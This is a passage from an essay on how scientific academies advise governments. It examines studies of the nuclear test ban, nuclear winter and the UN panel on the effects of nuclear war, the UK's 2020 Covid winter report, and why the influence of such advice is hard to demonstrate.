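Neither committee recommended for or against ratification, which is close to what Gottstein wanted. But the 2002 committee went a step beyond its technical findings by comparing the worst cases with and without a treaty. It judged that a world without a treaty, where more countries could develop advanced weapons, might be far more dangerous for the United States than secret tests under a ban.

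The implication would have been obvious to any senator. The comparison assumed only one goal, American security, so it did not favour either party. But it also depended on how foreign governments would behave, and physicists have less authority on that than on detecting explosions. The committee would have done better to label the comparison clearly as a political forecast.

Neither report led to another vote. Obama never asked the Senate to reconsider the treaty, the United States has still not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its own ratification in 2023. This does not necessarily mean the reports failed, because a senator could have accepted every technical finding and still opposed the treaty to keep the freedom to test. The reports could show which objections were technically weak, as a joint account of the risks could have done for the reactor near Munich, but not how much that freedom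 was worth.

### The effects of nuclear war

In the early 1980s a few scientists calculated that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war could block sunlight and cool the whole planet, ruining harvests even in countries that had stayed out of the war. They called this "nuclear winter". The academies examined the idea for the Department of Defense in the National Research Council's *The Effects on the Atmosphere of a Major Nuclear Exchange* (1985). For a large war between the superpowers, the committee's central estimate was about 180 million tonnes of smoke, with a plausible range of 20 to 650 million tonnes. It concluded that severe cooling was a clear possibility, but not a certainty.

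Scientists have disagreed about the danger ever since, largely according to who employs them. Ross (2025) reports in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that researchers at universities and civilian agencies have generally found that a nuclear war would probably disrupt the climate severely. Scientists at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons have generally been sceptical. Gottstein's examples left out disputes of this kind.

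The answer matters for strategy because threatening a first strike becomes less credible if even a successful one would destroy the attacker's own harvests. Ross thinks the weapons laboratories have an interest in playing down the danger, but he also writes that neither side was politically neutral. A scientist's employer may be a reason to check his work, but we cannot tell from it whether he is right. It is more useful to identify the step on which the two sides disagree. Most studies find that a large amount of soot high in the atmosphere would cool the Earth, and the dispute is over whether burning cities would send that much soot so high.

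Congress asked for a new assessment in its defence legislation for 2021, and the National Academies published *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* in June 2025. The report's front matter names the sponsor as the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), so the agency paying for the study also ran the weapons laboratories, which were on one side of the scientific dispute. The statement of task also excluded radioactive fallout, so the committee could not assess one of the best-known effects of nuclear weapons.

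The committee described four possible wars, involving 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. It pointed out that many older studies had assumed far more powerful arsenals than exist today, and that countries would probably use about half of their weapons. But it did no modelling of its own and did not estimate the outcome of any of these wars. It found that every step from explosion to famine adds uncertainty, and that uncertainty is greatest about the fires and how people would respond.

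The report's main recommendation was that government agencies organise comparisons in which different teams run their models on the same inputs. This is a good way to handle a dispute in which scientists' views divide by institution. Starting every team with the same amount of smoke shows whether they disagree because of their models or because of their assumptions about the fires. The committee made no recommendation about how many weapons to keep or when to use them, so the report is neutral on nuclear policy.

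After more than four years, the 2025 committee gave Congress a careful account of what scientists did not know, but little help in planning for it, such as deciding how much food to store. The committee could have listed the published estimates for wars of different sizes, with the assumptions behind them, without endorsing any. The 1985 committee had offered a range with much cruder models. The 2025 committee also called its own list of recommendations "daunting" but did not say which should come first.

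The United Nations is now studying the same subject more broadly. The UN disarmament office's page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* says the General Assembly set up the panel in December 2024 to examine radiological effects and the effects on climate, health, farming and the economy. France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against creating the panel, the United States abstained and China voted in favour, according to Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war*. The Secretary-General chose 21 scientists for their expertise and impartiality, while balancing regions and sexes. The General Assembly also told the panel to take evidence from affected communities and campaigners, which critics of expert committees should welcome.

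The UN panel's impartiality is open to some doubt. Jiji Press' *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* quotes the deputy chair, an atomic bomb survivor named Tomonaga, as hoping to influence nuclear states by showing that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race". A survivor has knowledge that no model can provide, but Tomonaga announced this conclusion before the panel had done its work, and it is much stronger than anything in the 2025 American study. The other 20 members can correct him, but governments that opposed the panel can now easily quote him against it.

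The panel met in Geneva on 18 September 2026. In November, Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) described the panel's work as still under way. The panel's report is due in 2027 and will be the first UN study of this kind since 1988.

### A winter report in six weeks

In June 2020 the British government's science office asked the Academy of Medical Sciences how Covid-19, influenza and cold weather might together affect the coming winter. The academy published its answer on 14 July. Imperial College London's *Prepare now for winter COVID-19 peak, warn infectious disease experts* (2020) reports that the study had 37 authors. They worked with a group of patients and carers and drew on three workshops with members of the public, so even a study done this quickly included some outside views.

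The best-known figure in the Academy of Medical Sciences' *Preparing for a challenging winter 2020/21* (2020) was 119,900 hospital deaths between September 2020 and June 2021, in a "reasonable worst-case scenario". In this scenario, each infected person would infect 1.7 others on average from September, and the government could not impose another lockdown as effective as the one in March. The figure excluded deaths in care homes and did not allow for dexamethasone, a drug that had just been shown to save lives.

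Even on these assumptions, the model's 95 per cent range ran from 24,500 to 251,000 deaths. Stephen Holgate, who led the group, told reporters, "This is not a prediction, but it is a possibility" (SABC News, *Worst-case UK winter could see 120 000 COVID deaths in second wave*, 2020). The group expected the government to step in if infections rose sharply, so it did not think the winter described by its headline figure was likely.

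The report went well beyond setting out options and called for more testing and contact tracing, a public information campaign, separate hospital areas for Covid-19 patients, and more flu vaccination. Most of this was uncontroversial, since nearly everyone wanted hospitals to be prepared. But the summary presented the measures as priorities without giving the cost of each or the number of deaths it might prevent, so a minister who could afford only some of them would not have known which to choose.

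Speed caused other problems. The report did not go through formal peer review, and it carried a disclaimer that it did not necessarily represent the academy's position. Yet the academy headlined its own press release "Prepare now for a winter COVID-19 peak, warns Academy of Medical Sciences". The disclaimer was honest, but most people would have seen only the headline. Leopoldina's lockdown statement later that year raised a similar problem.

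The following months were terrible, but they did not match the scenario. Official UK figures for deaths within 28 days of a positive test rose by roughly 86,500, from about 41,500 at the start of September 2020 to about 128,000 at the end of June 2021. That increase includes deaths outside hospital, so the number comparable with the scenario's 119,900 is even lower. The peak came in January, as in the scenario, but hospitals then had many more Covid-19 patients than in the spring, whereas in the scenario the two peaks were similar in size.

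The total lies well inside the model's range, but this is weak evidence that the model was right. The upper end of the range is ten times the lower. Several of the model's assumptions also failed that winter, and large errors in opposite directions can cancel out. A more contagious variant increased deaths, while two more lockdowns in England, dexamethasone and the first vaccinations reduced them.

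The report was more valuable as a warning. It told ministers in July that a second wave could be worse than the first and could arrive when hospitals were already full, and both happened. The Academy of Medical Sciences wrote another report the following summer, *COVID-19 preparing for the future* (2021), which suggests that it and the government thought the exercise was worth repeating.

### Why influence is hard to show

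Three days after the winter report came out, Prime Minister Boris Johnson announced £3 billion for the health service in England to prepare for winter, along with a large increase in testing. The government was already worried about the winter, and that worry probably led it both to request the report and to provide the money. It could hardly have put together a £3 billion plan in three days, although officials may have seen drafts or spoken to the authors earlier.

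The plutonium study raises the same difficulty. On 27 September 1993, two days before Gottstein gave his talk in Rome, the Clinton administration announced a policy that included several first steps in the direction CISAC was about to recommend. The committee welcomed these steps in its report the following year. Its members may have influenced officials in private, or both groups may have reached the same conclusion from the same facts.

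How often governments follow academies' advice is therefore a poor measure of its influence. If a government adopts 70 of 100 measures that academies recommend, but would have adopted 60 of those 70 anyway, the advice changed only ten decisions.

If officials adopt an unusual detail from a report, that is better evidence of its influence than if they agree with it in general. Many people wanted to dispose of surplus plutonium, but CISAC gave the spent fuel standard its central place in the debate, and the Department of Energy then used it to judge its own plans. The study therefore quite likely influenced how officials compared the options, even if they would have started a disposal programme without it. The winter report's proposals, such as more testing, were so common in July 2020 that their adoption would not show that the report had influenced officials.

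Advice that governments ignore is harder to trace. Officials rarely record that they read a report and did nothing, and a report may also stop a bad plan before anyone announces it. One surviving copy of the National Research Council's 1985 study has a distribution list from Lawrence Livermore, a weapons laboratory. The list includes Edward Teller, a physicist there and a prominent critic of nuclear winter. It shows that the study reached people who disagreed with it, but not whether it changed their minds.

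A warning can also prevent the event it describes. If ministers act on a forecast of 119,900 deaths and far fewer people die, critics may say that the scientists exaggerated. The forecast would look accurate if ministers ignored it and the deaths occurred, but the advice would have failed. An academy can reduce this confusion by publishing separate forecasts for different policies, such as no new restrictions, a short lockdown in October or a long one in January. Anyone can then compare events with the forecast for the policy the government chose.

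Gottstein and Matz proposed a more general review, in which scientists would examine the measures already under way on a problem, compare the results with those desired, and ask whether earlier recommendations would have done better and what had prevented governments from adopting them. The proposal is sensible, but it doesn't include a record of what the government intended before it received the advice. Without one, a reviewer will tend to credit the academy with decisions that ministers had already made. When an academy agrees to a study, it could ask the ministry for a short statement of current plans and publish that statement with the report.

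### The European committee that never existed

CISAC cannot be compared with a European version because Europe has not set one up. Gottstein hoped for one for a quarter of a century, but in *The Amaldi Conferences. Their Past and Their Potential Future* he admitted, "There is no European CISAC." Most academies had hesitated from the start, but he thought that European integration had improved the chances and that Brussels might pay for the committee.

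In Moscow in February 1987, five years before Scowcroft's request, Edoardo Amaldi suggested preparing to burn the material from unwanted nuclear weapons in reactors. The Italian academy's working group on arms control made the destruction of surplus warheads its first project, and the first Amaldi Conference discussed his suggestion in 1988. In Washington, a similar idea became government policy after the president's adviser had asked for a study of it. This suggests that access to decision-makers matters at least as much as expertise, though the comparison is slightly unfair to the Italians because their government had no nuclear warheads of its own to destroy.
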